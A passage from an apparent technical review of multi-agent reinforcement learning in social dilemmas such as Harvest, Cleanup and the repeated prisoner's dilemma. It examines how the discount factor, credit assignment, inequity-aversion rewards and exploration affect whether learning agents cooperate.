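In the tragedy that followed, the agents collected apples so quickly that none were left by about the middle of an episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had moved at random.

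The recovery began around episode 1,500, in the phase the researchers call maturity. Agents learned that they could keep a scarce apple by removing a rival, and later they fired even when apples were more abundant. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

The apples had time to regrow because the time-outs left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, not because the agents had become more restrained. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability ended up much lower, and agents often exhausted the apples before the episode was over.

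In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to guard a territory and harvest it sustainably, and it collected more than the others from a smaller part of the map. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. The armed agent was in effect the sole owner of its territory, so it benefited from leaving apples to regrow.

Exclusion also made rewards less equal. On maps with walled regions, inequality was greater when each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

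Firing the beam was itself a social dilemma. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that didn't, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it, even though the average return was highest when only five did.

A higher γ raises the value of both leaving an apple and driving away a rival, since each gives up reward now for more later. If agents with a high γ kept the apples from running out, that alone would not show that they had learned restraint, because they might have driven rivals away instead.

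### Endangered apples

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses HarvestPatch, a later version of the game that makes restraint easier to measure. Apples grow in separate patches, and each apple helps the others in its patch regrow but has no effect on other patches. A patch therefore survives as long as one apple remains, and the researchers call that last one an endangered apple. A group that never eats endangered apples can keep harvesting indefinitely, so eating one is a clear act of defection.

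McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In this version, the beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user. Selfish agents used it heavily at first and had negative returns, then learned to stop attacking each other. They still took the endangered apples, and their groups ended with an average collective return of 588.

The researchers also gave agents in some populations an extra reward for a particular division of income between themselves and others. Agents rewarded for an equal division did little better than selfish ones, with a return of 666. Altruistic agents, rewarded when others got most of the income, reached 1,553, although a small part of the population received most of that return. The apples could therefore support far higher returns than selfish agents achieved.

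*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar gap with γ fixed at 0.99. In the standard game, ten ordinary Q-learners peaked at about 67 apples each early in training, then fell to about 50. The average step at which they collected apples fell from 480 to 260. Although they had a time-out beam and trained for 10,000 episodes, their returns did not recover, unlike those of Perolat and colleagues' agents. Recovery through conflict evidently depends on details of the game or the learners.

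Wu's other agents rated each other, and each agent's reputation was added to its reward. An agent's reputation fell when it ate one of the last two apples in view and rose when it stood beside such an apple without eating it. These agents collected more than 110 apples each, so a γ of 0.99 didn't rule out sustainable harvesting. The reputation reward encouraged an agent to hold back regardless of its share of the later apples, and it arrived much sooner than those apples.

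### The missing discount sweep

No known study systematically varies the discount factor γ in Harvest or its companion game, Cleanup, though a thesis or technical report may have done so. The best-known studies mostly hold γ fixed and vary something else. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, added rewards that resemble envy and guilt. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) varies concern for others and for fairness in both games, and the benchmark *SocialJax* (2025) compares learning algorithms and ways of sharing rewards. In a simpler commons, *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) varies the regrowth rate and the weight that agents give to their neighbours' rewards.

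An appendix to the paper by Perolat and colleagues comes closest to a sweep of γ. It plots the returns of agents with γ values of 0.99 and 0.9 in groups that mix the two in different proportions, but the text doesn't discuss the result. Returns would also be hard to interpret, because patient agents could earn more either by preserving apples or by excluding rivals more effectively. A proper sweep would need to count endangered apples eaten and shots fired separately, preferably with and without the beam.

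Researchers can calculate the threshold value of γ for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but nobody has measured it in Harvest. It is therefore unclear whether the usual γ of 0.99 is well above the threshold, below it, or irrelevant because the agents do not respond to each other's restraint. Garrido-Merchán warns that an effect of γ can be mistaken for an effect of the learning method, so this gap also affects comparisons of algorithms.

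### Single foragers at four discount factors

The evidence is better for agents that forage alone. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) studies agents in a three-dimensional world with two patches. The reward for being in a patch shrinks by about 1 per cent with each step spent there, and entering one patch restores the other's reward in full. The agent has to decide when to leave a patch and travel, without reward, to the other.

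Ecologists use the marginal value theorem to predict when a forager should leave a patch. Under this rule, the forager leaves when the patch's current reward per step falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time. The rule ignores discounting. An agent that discounts future rewards should stay longer, because reward in the current patch is immediate and reaching a richer patch takes time.

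The game's rules determine the size of this effect. For a journey of 58 steps, about the average in the experiment, the best stay in a patch is about 91 steps without discounting, 94 at a γ of 0.999, 119 at 0.99 and 620 at 0.9. At 0.9, the agent discounts the next patch so heavily that it should stay in the current one until it yields almost nothing.

Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount factors. On average, the twelve agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum, and agents with a higher γ came closer to that optimum. In the paper, "higher temporal discounting rates" means higher γ, though the phrase could suggest the reverse. In the fitted line, the excess fell by about 2.8 steps for each 0.001 increase in γ. When the researchers accounted for each agent's γ, the average excess was 0.9 steps, which was not distinguishable from zero.

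With only three agents per setting, the slope is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the theory. Short-sighted agents overused a patch because their objective made that the best choice, and the near-zero average excess suggests they pursued it competently. However, the experiment has no competing agents and no lasting damage, since even an exhausted patch recovers completely.

A higher γ also helps only if the agent can learn from delayed rewards. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) adapted a Harvest map to a similar single-agent task. An agent with a γ of 0.997 showed no sign of learning. Another, with a γ of 0.995, learned to predict how its surroundings would change and came close to the theorem's recommendation, though it still tended to stay too long. The two used different algorithms, neither of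 them tuned, so the comparison shows that a higher γ can accompany worse foraging but doesn't isolate its effect.

### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) uses an economic model of two countries fishing the same waters to show exactly what patience can achieve with a shared resource. The solution extends to any number of players, *N*.

Let *x* be the stock of fish at the start of a period, measured so that an unfished stock settles at 1. After the players make their catches, the remaining stock *r* regrows to *r*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.9, a remaining stock of 0.5 grows to about 0.54. A player who catches *c* gets a payoff of ln *c*, so each doubling of the catch adds the same amount to the payoff. Payoffs are discounted by a factor of γ per period.

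Look for an equilibrium in which every player always takes the same fraction *s* of the stock, whatever happened before. Nobody punishes anybody. If the stock is 1 per cent larger today, each catch is 1 per cent larger today, about α per cent larger next period, about α² per cent larger in the period after, and so on. The stock is therefore worth *A* + *B* ln *x* to each player, where *A* is a constant and

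$$B = 1 + \alpha\gamma + (\alpha\gamma)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\alpha\gamma}.$$

Each player chooses *c* knowing that the others will take (*N*−1)*sx*. Leaving out constants, the player maximises

$$\ln c + \alpha\gamma B \,\ln\big(x - (N-1)sx - c\big).$$

At the best choice, a slightly larger catch adds as much to today's payoff as it removes from the future:

$$\frac{1}{c} = \frac{\alpha\gamma B}{x-(N-1)sx-c}.$$

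In equilibrium this player also takes the fraction *s*, so *c* = *sx*. Substituting this and the value of *B* gives

$$\frac{1-Ns}{s} = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Ns = \frac{N(1-\alpha\gamma)}{N-(N-1)\alpha\gamma}.$$

*Ns* is the share of the stock that the group takes in each period. A sole owner takes a share of 1−αγ, as would *N* players who could commit to maximising their combined payoff. The table uses α = 0.9. Its last two columns show the catch per period once the stock has settled, as a percentage of the largest sustainable catch.

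| γ | Share a sole owner takes | Share five players take | Owner's long-run catch | Five players' long-run catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 86% | 1% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 54% | 74% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 38% | over 99% | 13% |
| No discounting | 10% | 36% | 100% | 17% |

Players overuse the stock much less when they are more patient. As γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the combined take of five players falls from 86 per cent of the stock to 38 per cent. Players who don't discount at all still take 36 per cent, and their long-run catch is about a sixth of what the stock could provide.

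The remaining overuse comes from sharing. A player who leaves a fish in the water gives up the whole fish, while the other four take most of the benefit. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) gives the same reason for overharvesting in Harvest, that self-interested players capture only part of the gain from regrowth. Sharing has the same effect as a much lower γ. The five players take 38 per cent of the stock with a nominal horizon of 100 periods, but a sole owner would take that much only with a γ of about 0.69, a nominal horizon of three periods. Overuse increases with group size. At a γ of 0.99, two players take 20 per cent of the stock and 64 players take 89 per cent.

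These values of γ apply to a whole round of regrowth, so they do not carry over directly to a game that discounts at every step. In the version of Harvest that Perolat and colleagues used, an apple takes between 10 and 100 steps to return on average. A γ of 0.99 per step equals 0.90 over 10 steps and 0.37 over 100. The usual setting in Harvest therefore does not make agents especially patient by the standard of the fish war, and a sweep of γ that extended up to 0.999 would be more informative than one that went down from 0.99.

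The model is stricter than Harvest because its players cannot respond to overfishing. Players who could threaten to fish harder after a violation might sustain a smaller catch if they were patient enough. The model is more lenient in another respect, because the fish always recover if the players stop fishing, however few fish are left. It therefore has neither Harvest's permanently bare patches nor a tipping point.

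Danassis, Erden and Faltings trained up to 64 agents with a γ of 0.99 in a simulated fishery with a different growth rule (*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, 2021). The agents could see their own previous effort and catch, but not the stock or the other agents. Larger groups needed more fish per agent to avoid depletion. Unless the researchers gave them a way to coordinate, groups of 32 and 64 avoided depletion only when fish were so plentiful that even fishing at full effort was sustainable.

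The agents coordinated using a counter that cycled through arbitrary numbers and was visible to all of them. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish on some numbers while the other two rested, and then the pairs swapped roles. Across the settings tested, the counter raised the group's total reward by an average of 258 per cent, with no change in γ.

In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024), agents had to learn within a single lifetime, with no chance to start again after exhausting the resource. Agents that remembered the last 25 observations often learned to forage sustainably when alone. In groups of ten, agents with the same kind of memory foraged less greedily as the resource ran down, but too late to save it, and they survived to the end in only 14 per cent of runs.

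## Cleanup: unpaid work whose benefit comes later

Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples alone, but in its companion game, Cleanup, they cooperate by clearing waste from a river. Apples grow in a separate orchard. They grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a certain level of waste they don't grow at all. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam but get no reward for doing so. The beam has a short range, as McKee and colleagues point out, so an agent must leave the orchard to clean. The extra apples grow later, and any agent can eat them.

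*Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that defined these dilemmas, gives the rules of Cleanup. On each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point apples stop growing. To keep the river from getting dirtier, the group has to clear about one piece of waste every two steps. Each episode of 1,000 steps begins with the river just past that 40 per cent limit, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Once some agents are cleaning, each of the others earns more by staying in the orchard.

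### Too small a share, or too long a wait

A selfish agent might choose not to clean because its share of the benefit is too small or because the benefit comes too late. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to clean, and 40 steps later the cleaning produces three extra apples, which a group of five shares equally. The cleaner gets back 0.6 of an apple, so cleaning leaves it worse off at any discount factor (γ), even though the group gains two apples overall.

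In a group of two, the cleaner gets back 1.5 apples, so cleaning is worthwhile if the agent is patient enough:

$$1.5\,\gamma^{40} \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/40} \approx 0.990.$$

| γ | Value now of 0.6 apples after 40 steps | Value now of 1.5 apples after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.58 | 1.44 |
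| No discounting | 0.60 | 1.50 |

At the common default discount factor of 0.99, the apples an agent in the group of two gains by cleaning are worth only 0.3 per cent more than the apple it gives up. At 0.999, the advantage is substantial, but the agent still has to learn that the apples came from its cleaning. If it has only learned to link events up to 20 steps apart, it will link cleaning to the apple it gave up but not to the 1.5 apples it gained. Its effective horizon is then 20 steps, although the discount factor gives a nominal horizon of 1,000 steps.

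### Guilt and envy as extra rewards

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five independent learners in Cleanup and Harvest, using a method called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. Each agent's neural network produces a policy and an estimate *V* of the return it can expect from its current state. Twenty-four copies of each agent play in parallel to supply experience. After an action, the learner calculates how much better things went than it expected:

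$$A_t = \big(u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t),$$

where *u* is the reward on each step and *k* is the number of rewards it observes before relying on an estimate. A positive result makes the action more likely in future. If the benefit of cleaning arrives after those *k* steps, it counts only through the estimate *V*, so the agent must already have learned that a cleaner river leads to more apples.

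The paper's text does not state the value of γ. The most likely value is 0.99, because *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used it in the same two games.

Agents rewarded only for their own apples did poorly as a group. The researchers then added a penalty for inequality, based on a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An agent with this inequity aversion loses reward when others are doing better than it is, which the researchers compare to envy, or when it is doing better than others, which they compare to guilt. Because two agents rarely eat on the same step, the comparison uses a running total *e* of each agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. In simplified notation, agent *i* receives

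$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0),$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward from the game and *N* is the number of agents. The first penalty is envy and the second is guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

| Extra penalty | Effect in Cleanup | Effect in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Much more cooperation | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
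| Envy | No increase in cooperation | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it provides apples for the others. Guilt is a less reliable guide in Harvest, because which agent is ahead depends on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples.

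Envy affects cooperation by leading agents to punish others. In these versions of both games, as in HarvestPatch, agents can fire a beam that takes a lot of reward from the target and a little from the user. An envious agent in Harvest learns to fine rivals while they are overharvesting, which discourages them at the right time and place. However, the fines cancel much of what the group gains. In Cleanup, fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

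Guilty agents are also easy to exploit, and guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it. One conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues raised the same concern about exploitation, and another doubted that the benefits would extend beyond the selected games.

### When the signal came late

In the experiment most relevant to the discount factor, Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties. They delayed guilt in Cleanup, measuring the group's total reward, and envy in Harvest, measuring how many apples the group ate. In both games, the delay removed the benefit of the penalty. They do not give the length of the delays in the text.

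Hughes and colleagues concluded that inequity aversion helps mainly with temporal credit assignment. Free-riding in Cleanup brings apples quickly, while its harm to the group builds up slowly. Guilt penalizes the free-rider within a few steps, so the agent does not have to learn about the slower consequences. They call this an early warning system. Another version of the work, *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), names credit assignment in its title and stresses the time lag between free-riding and its harm in its abstract.

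On this interpretation, the agents' effective horizon was shorter than their nominal horizon of 100 steps. With a γ of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 10 steps late keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one that arrives 40 steps late keeps 67 per cent. An agent that could connect its actions with consequences up to 100 steps later would still respond to most of the penalty. If cooperation disappeared at delays like these, the agents were not making that connection, despite the high γ.

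A late penalty can also discourage the wrong action. Suppose an agent eats several apples, starts cleaning the river, and only then receives the penalty for getting ahead. Learning methods such as A3C usually assign the most credit or blame to recent actions, so the agent may become less likely to clean. This error can average out over many episodes, but the agent needs more experience to learn which actions caused the penalty.

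### Did the agents' aims change?

A rival explanation is that guilt and envy change the agents' incentives. An agent that loses reward for being ahead has a reason to clean even if it can already recognise delayed consequences. The delay experiment was meant to separate the two explanations by changing the timing of the penalty but not its size. But delay also reduces the penalty's weight in the objective, possibly by a lot.

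Guilt is stronger than its coefficient of 0.05 suggests, because the agent pays the penalty on every step until the difference in recent rewards fades. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the running total faded by 2.5 per cent per step. At that rate, an apple that puts an agent one ahead of everyone else eventually costs it 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. Discounted at a γ of 0.99, the cost is

$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.99\times0.975} \approx 1.44.$$

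The apple itself is worth only 1, so a guilty agent that is already ahead would do better not to eat it. Guilt therefore changes the agent's aims substantially. If the penalty arrives 36 steps late, its discounted value falls to about 1. With a delay of 100 steps it falls to 0.53, and eating is worthwhile again, even for an agent that correctly attributes the penalty to eating.

The likely explanation depends on the length of the delay. If cooperation disappeared at a delay of 10 steps, poor credit assignment is the better explanation, because the discounted penalty would still have been 1.30. If it disappeared only at 100 steps, discounting could account for it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by increasing the delayed penalty just enough to cancel the discounting. If the agents still did not cooperate, the problem would be in what they had learned.

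The theoretical argument in the supplement by Hughes and colleagues also combines timing and incentives. In the short run, let a free-rider earn *d* and a cleaner earn *c*, with *d* greater than *c*, and let *s* be the share of agents that clean. The average payoff is *d* − (*d*−*c*)*s*. If guilt takes away *g* times the free-rider's lead over the average, the free-rider is left with

$$d - g(d-c)s,$$

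which is less than *c* when *gs* is greater than 1. With *g* = 2, cleaning gives the higher short-term payoff once more than half the group cleans. Agents then do not need to foresee the long-term benefit, because guilt has changed the payoff they receive straight away. The argument also explains why some agents must be cooperating before guilt can help. According to the paper, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

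Other experiments change agents' incentives without making the benefit of cooperation arrive sooner. Across a range of social dilemmas in *SocialJax*, independent learners earned more in total when they received the whole group's reward than when they received only their own. At least part of the selfish agents' failure was therefore due to incentives.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* used a two-agent version of Cleanup. In one setting, the cleaning beam failed half the time, but in all ten runs with selfish agents, one agent still learned to clean while the other only collected apples. The measured inequality implies that the cleaner got about a sixth of the apples. When both agents instead received the average of their rewards, the share of steps spent cleaning rose from 18 to 28 per cent, and they collected 50 per cent more apples.

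The selfish cleaner evidently learned that some unpaid work was worth doing, so the delay did not completely prevent cleaning. This is consistent with the example above, in which cleaning can be worthwhile in a group of two but not in a group of five. But the result depends on the map. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) describes a small two-agent version in which one agent starts in the river and the other near the orchard, and reports that the dilemma seemed unsolvable there without additional incentives.

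The two-agent comparison also gives some support to the reviewer who doubted that inequity aversion would work generally. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents collected 0.14 apples per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents, and their results varied widely between runs. In Harvest, they collected less than selfish agents, 0.43 against 0.49. A method that combined concern for others' future rewards with a preference for equality did much better, reaching 0.31 in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest.

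Agents can also have a selfish reason to clean if others respond to their behaviour. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) tests this with imitators that learn to match another agent's contribution. The agent playing alongside them contributed far more than selfish agents did and earned a much higher return. In the five-agent example above, if the other four immediately match each spell of cleaning, the original cleaner gets back 3 apples instead of 0.6, and cleaning is worthwhile at any γ above about 0.973. Reciprocity can therefore make cleaning worthwhile at a γ where it otherwise would not be, provided the agent learns that the others will respond.

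### Rewards found by evolution

Hughes and colleagues took guilt and envy from economics and tuned their strengths by hand. Wang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm to find an extra reward for the same two games. They trained a population of 50 agents in groups of five. A very small neural network calculated each agent's extra reward from what all five players had recently earned or expected to earn. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agents' policies, while the evolutionary algorithm selected and altered the reward networks.

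Learning and selection worked over different time spans. At the start of an episode, a learner with a γ of 0.99 gives almost no weight to rewards near the end. Selection used the undiscounted total reward from all 1,000 steps, averaged over roughly the last thousand episodes. Groups that cleaned had done better in the long run, so selection could favor networks that rewarded cleaning immediately, even if no individual learner could detect that benefit.

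Measuring rewards over a longer period is not enough to produce cooperation if selection acts on individuals, because a free-rider in a group of cleaners still earns more than they do. Wang and colleagues cite a prediction from evolutionary theory that altruism will not evolve through individual selection when agents meet at random. They therefore also tested a version in which all five players in a group used the same reward network, which was selected based on the group's total reward. Each agent's policy was still selected based on its own return.

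The shared networks resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed fairness rule, and γ stayed at 0.99. This shows that a suitable immediate reward can produce cooperation without a higher γ. But it does not distinguish between the two explanations for the earlier results, because a shared network selected for the group's benefit changes both the agents' incentives and the timing of their feedback.

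### Hidden gifts

The learning problem is easier to isolate in a task without a conflict of interest. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed one with two agents, two locked doors and a single key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are opened within the 150-step episode. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. They call dropping the key a hidden gift because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other left it there.

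Once an agent has opened its door, it gains nothing by keeping the key. If the other agent can use the key, dropping it is the better choice at any γ above 0, so neither selfishness nor impatience can explain a failure to share.

Yet all nine learning methods that Malenfant and Richards tested obtained the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. With some methods, agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards. With several others, agents stopped dropping the key altogether and did not learn to open their own doors reliably. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem.

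Giving agents a record of their own last action helped more. Their networks already had some memory, so an agent could then know, when the joint reward arrived, that it had dropped the key earlier. With this record, agents using a basic policy-gradient method, which directly makes successful actions more likely, obtained the joint reward much more often than random agents. The three more elaborate methods still failed with the same information. How far back an agent can trace a reward therefore depends on what it remembers and how it learns, as well as on γ.

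Dropping the key was also hard to learn because it brings a reward only if the other agent has learned to find the key and open its door, so the value of dropping it changes during training. In the 2026 version of their paper, Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the learning rule based on how changes in an agent's policy affect the joint reward, which made success more consistent between runs. The best version of the correction used only the agent's own policy, but it required knowing which part of the reward was joint.

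Cleanup has a milder form of the same problem. An agent sees a 15-by-15-square area of a 25-by-18 map, so it may not see the river while picking apples. It may have no direct sign that its own or another agent's earlier cleaning produced the apples in front of it.

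## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between two Q-learners

The repeated prisoner's dilemma avoids most of Cleanup's complications because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. For a given strategy, cooperation is stable when the discount factor (γ) is above an exact threshold. Whether two learners reach that strategy also depends on their memory, their starting estimates and how often they try random moves.

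### Learners without memory

The simplest Q-learner for this game keeps two value estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each combines the expected reward in this round with γ times the value of the best move in the next. A learner with no record of the last round sees the same situation whichever move it makes, so the second part is identical for both moves. If the partner cooperates with probability *p* and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference is

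$$Q(\text{defect}) - Q(\text{cooperate}) = \big[5p + (1-p)\big] - 3p = 1 + p.$$

Defecting is better than cooperating by 1 to 2 points whatever the discount factor, because a partner without memory cannot punish defection.

γ still affects how they learn. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied learners of this kind with the same payoffs. Their agents usually chose the move with the higher estimate but sometimes chose the other. With the settings used, the only balance point has each agent cooperating 23 per cent of the time, at every γ. When γ was 0.8, however, the agents did not settle there. In one run that began with both agents likely to cooperate, they seemed to have learned mutual cooperation and kept it up for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and the pair went into a cycle that continued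 indefinitely.

The agents cooperated for a long time because their estimates of the value of defecting were out of date. A Q-learner updates only the value of the move it makes. With γ = 0.8 and a partner that always cooperates, cooperating is worth 3/(1−0.8) = 15 and defecting once is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But an agent that nearly always cooperates rarely updates its estimate for defecting, so that estimate can stay far too low for a very long time. In the analysis by Goll and colleagues, the balance point became unstable once γ exceeded about 0.75.

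Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found similar cycles in another version of the game. Each player has two dollars and may put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. When *g* was large, learners without memory cycled between cooperation and defection without retaliating. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) concludes that this kind of cooperation must eventually fail, though slowly. With *g* at 1.6, raising γ delayed the failure modestly at a learning rate of 0.05 and greatly at 0.15. A researcher who stopped such an experiment early could easily mistake the delay for stable cooperation.

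### The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift

A learner that remembers one round can distinguish four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only the learner defected, or only its opponent did. It keeps eight Q-values, one for each move in each situation. A strategy is a choice of move in each situation, so there are 16 possible strategies. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that only three of them can be stable when both players use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. Of these, only win-stay lose-shift reliably restores cooperation after a random defection.

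To find its threshold, suppose that the partner plays win-stay, lose-shift and that both players have just cooperated. A player who keeps cooperating gets the reward for mutual cooperation, *R*, in each of the next two rounds. One who defects gets the temptation payoff, *T*. The players have then made different moves, so both defect in the next round and get *P*. After that they have made the same move, and both return to cooperating. The two paths are identical from the third round on, so cooperation is better when

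$$R + \gamma R > T + \gamma P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting in one round, and the denominator is what the player loses in the round of punishment. The same condition applies after mutual defection, when the partner is about to cooperate again. After a lone defection, defecting is the best reply at any γ, because a player who cooperates then gets the lowest payoff and delays the return to cooperation.

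With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/2 = 1, so no γ below 1 is high enough. With 6, 4, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/3. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran the second game at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.2, with two agents taking turns to learn the best reply to each other. They concluded that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only when γ is large enough.

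### From mutual defection to cooperation

Always defecting is stable at every γ, so agents that start there might never leave. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can leave it in self-play, where both players act from a single shared table of estimates. Their example uses the shared-pool game with *g* at 1.8, which gives payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 0.2 and a round of punishment loses 1.6, so the threshold for γ is 0.125. They set γ to 0.6, which is above the threshold.

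The proof begins with agents that always defect and never explore. The following starting Q-values are illustrative, but they meet the theorem's conditions. In the state after mutual defection, both agents have Q-values of 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. In the state after mutual cooperation, the Q-values are 8 for cooperating and 8.5 for defecting.

1. Both agents defect in every round, so they update only the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Endless mutual defection is really worth 2/(1−0.6) = 5, and the estimate falls from 7 towards 5. When it drops below 6, cooperating looks better and both agents switch.
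2. The agents now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. This strategy is called lose-shift. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, its true value under alternation. When it drops below 8, both agents start cooperating there too.
3. The agents cooperate in every round. Their estimate for doing so rises from 8 towards 3.6/(1−0.6) = 9, which gives them no reason to change again.

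The two Q-learners would still defect after a round in which their moves differed, as they would have at the start, so their strategy is now win-stay, lose-shift.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic because the agents never try cooperation at random. They try it only when their estimate for defecting falls below their untested estimate for cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 4, the estimate for defecting would have settled at 5 and the agents would have kept defecting. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 6, the agents would have kept alternating. In the simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, breaking any one of the theorem's conditions on the starting values prevented win-stay, lose-shift.

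The temptation payoff plays no part in these three steps, because two identical agents that never explore always make the same move and so never learn what defecting alone would earn. By the same arithmetic, they could follow this path with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which win-stay, lose-shift is never stable, or in the shared-pool game at a γ of 0.1, which is below the threshold. A low γ makes the path harder to find, because the starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 5 and 6.5 when γ is 0.6, but between 2.22 and 2.38 when γ is 0.1. The threshold matters only once the agents make random moves and learn what they could gain by defecting alone.

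A second theorem allows for random exploratory moves. If exploration is rare enough and the learning rate is small, the agents very probably reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift, after a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. This doesn't guarantee full cooperation, since agents playing lose-shift cooperate in only half the rounds. Exploration has to be rare because each random move changes an estimate that must stay fixed for the proof to work, and because frequent random moves make win-stay, lose-shift less rewarding.

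Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Small values of both usually led to cooperation. When each agent made the lower-valued move a fifth of the time, no run led to cooperation. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable with so much exploration. But by their own formula, cooperating still has an advantage of 0.12 over defecting at that rate, compared with 0.76 without exploration. That advantage may be too small for the agents' noisy estimates to preserve.

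They also trained a small neural network in place of the table, with γ listed as 0.8. They first had it play several hundred iterations against a random partner to get suitable starting estimates. The network's moves couldn't influence this partner, so it learned to defect. But a random partner cooperates half the time, so always defecting against it is worth 14.5, whereas mutual defection is worth only 10. The network's estimates were therefore optimistic when it began to play against itself, and it reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

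These experiments show that a nominal horizon of 2.5 to 5 rounds can be enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect is small. Both values of γ are far above the threshold, so the experiments do not test what happens as γ approaches it.

### Two separate learners and the effect of noise

Self-play spares the agents the difficulty of adapting to a partner that learns separately. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each player its own estimates. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. If agents choose at random in a fraction ε of rounds, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when

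$$\gamma > \frac{2(T-1)+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2},$$

where *S* is the payoff for cooperating alone. In one of their games, *T* is 1.5 and *S* is −0.2. The threshold there is 0.50 without exploration, 0.60 when a tenth of moves are random and 0.93 when three tenths are. If more than about a third are random, no γ is high enough. Exploration makes future cooperation less certain, so the agents need more patience to make up for it.

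Barfuss and Meylahn then set γ to 0.99 and measured how often the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift. They first removed chance from the learning process by basing each update on the exact average result of the agents' current strategies. At most 40 to 50 per cent of 250 random sets of starting estimates led to the strategy, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both low.

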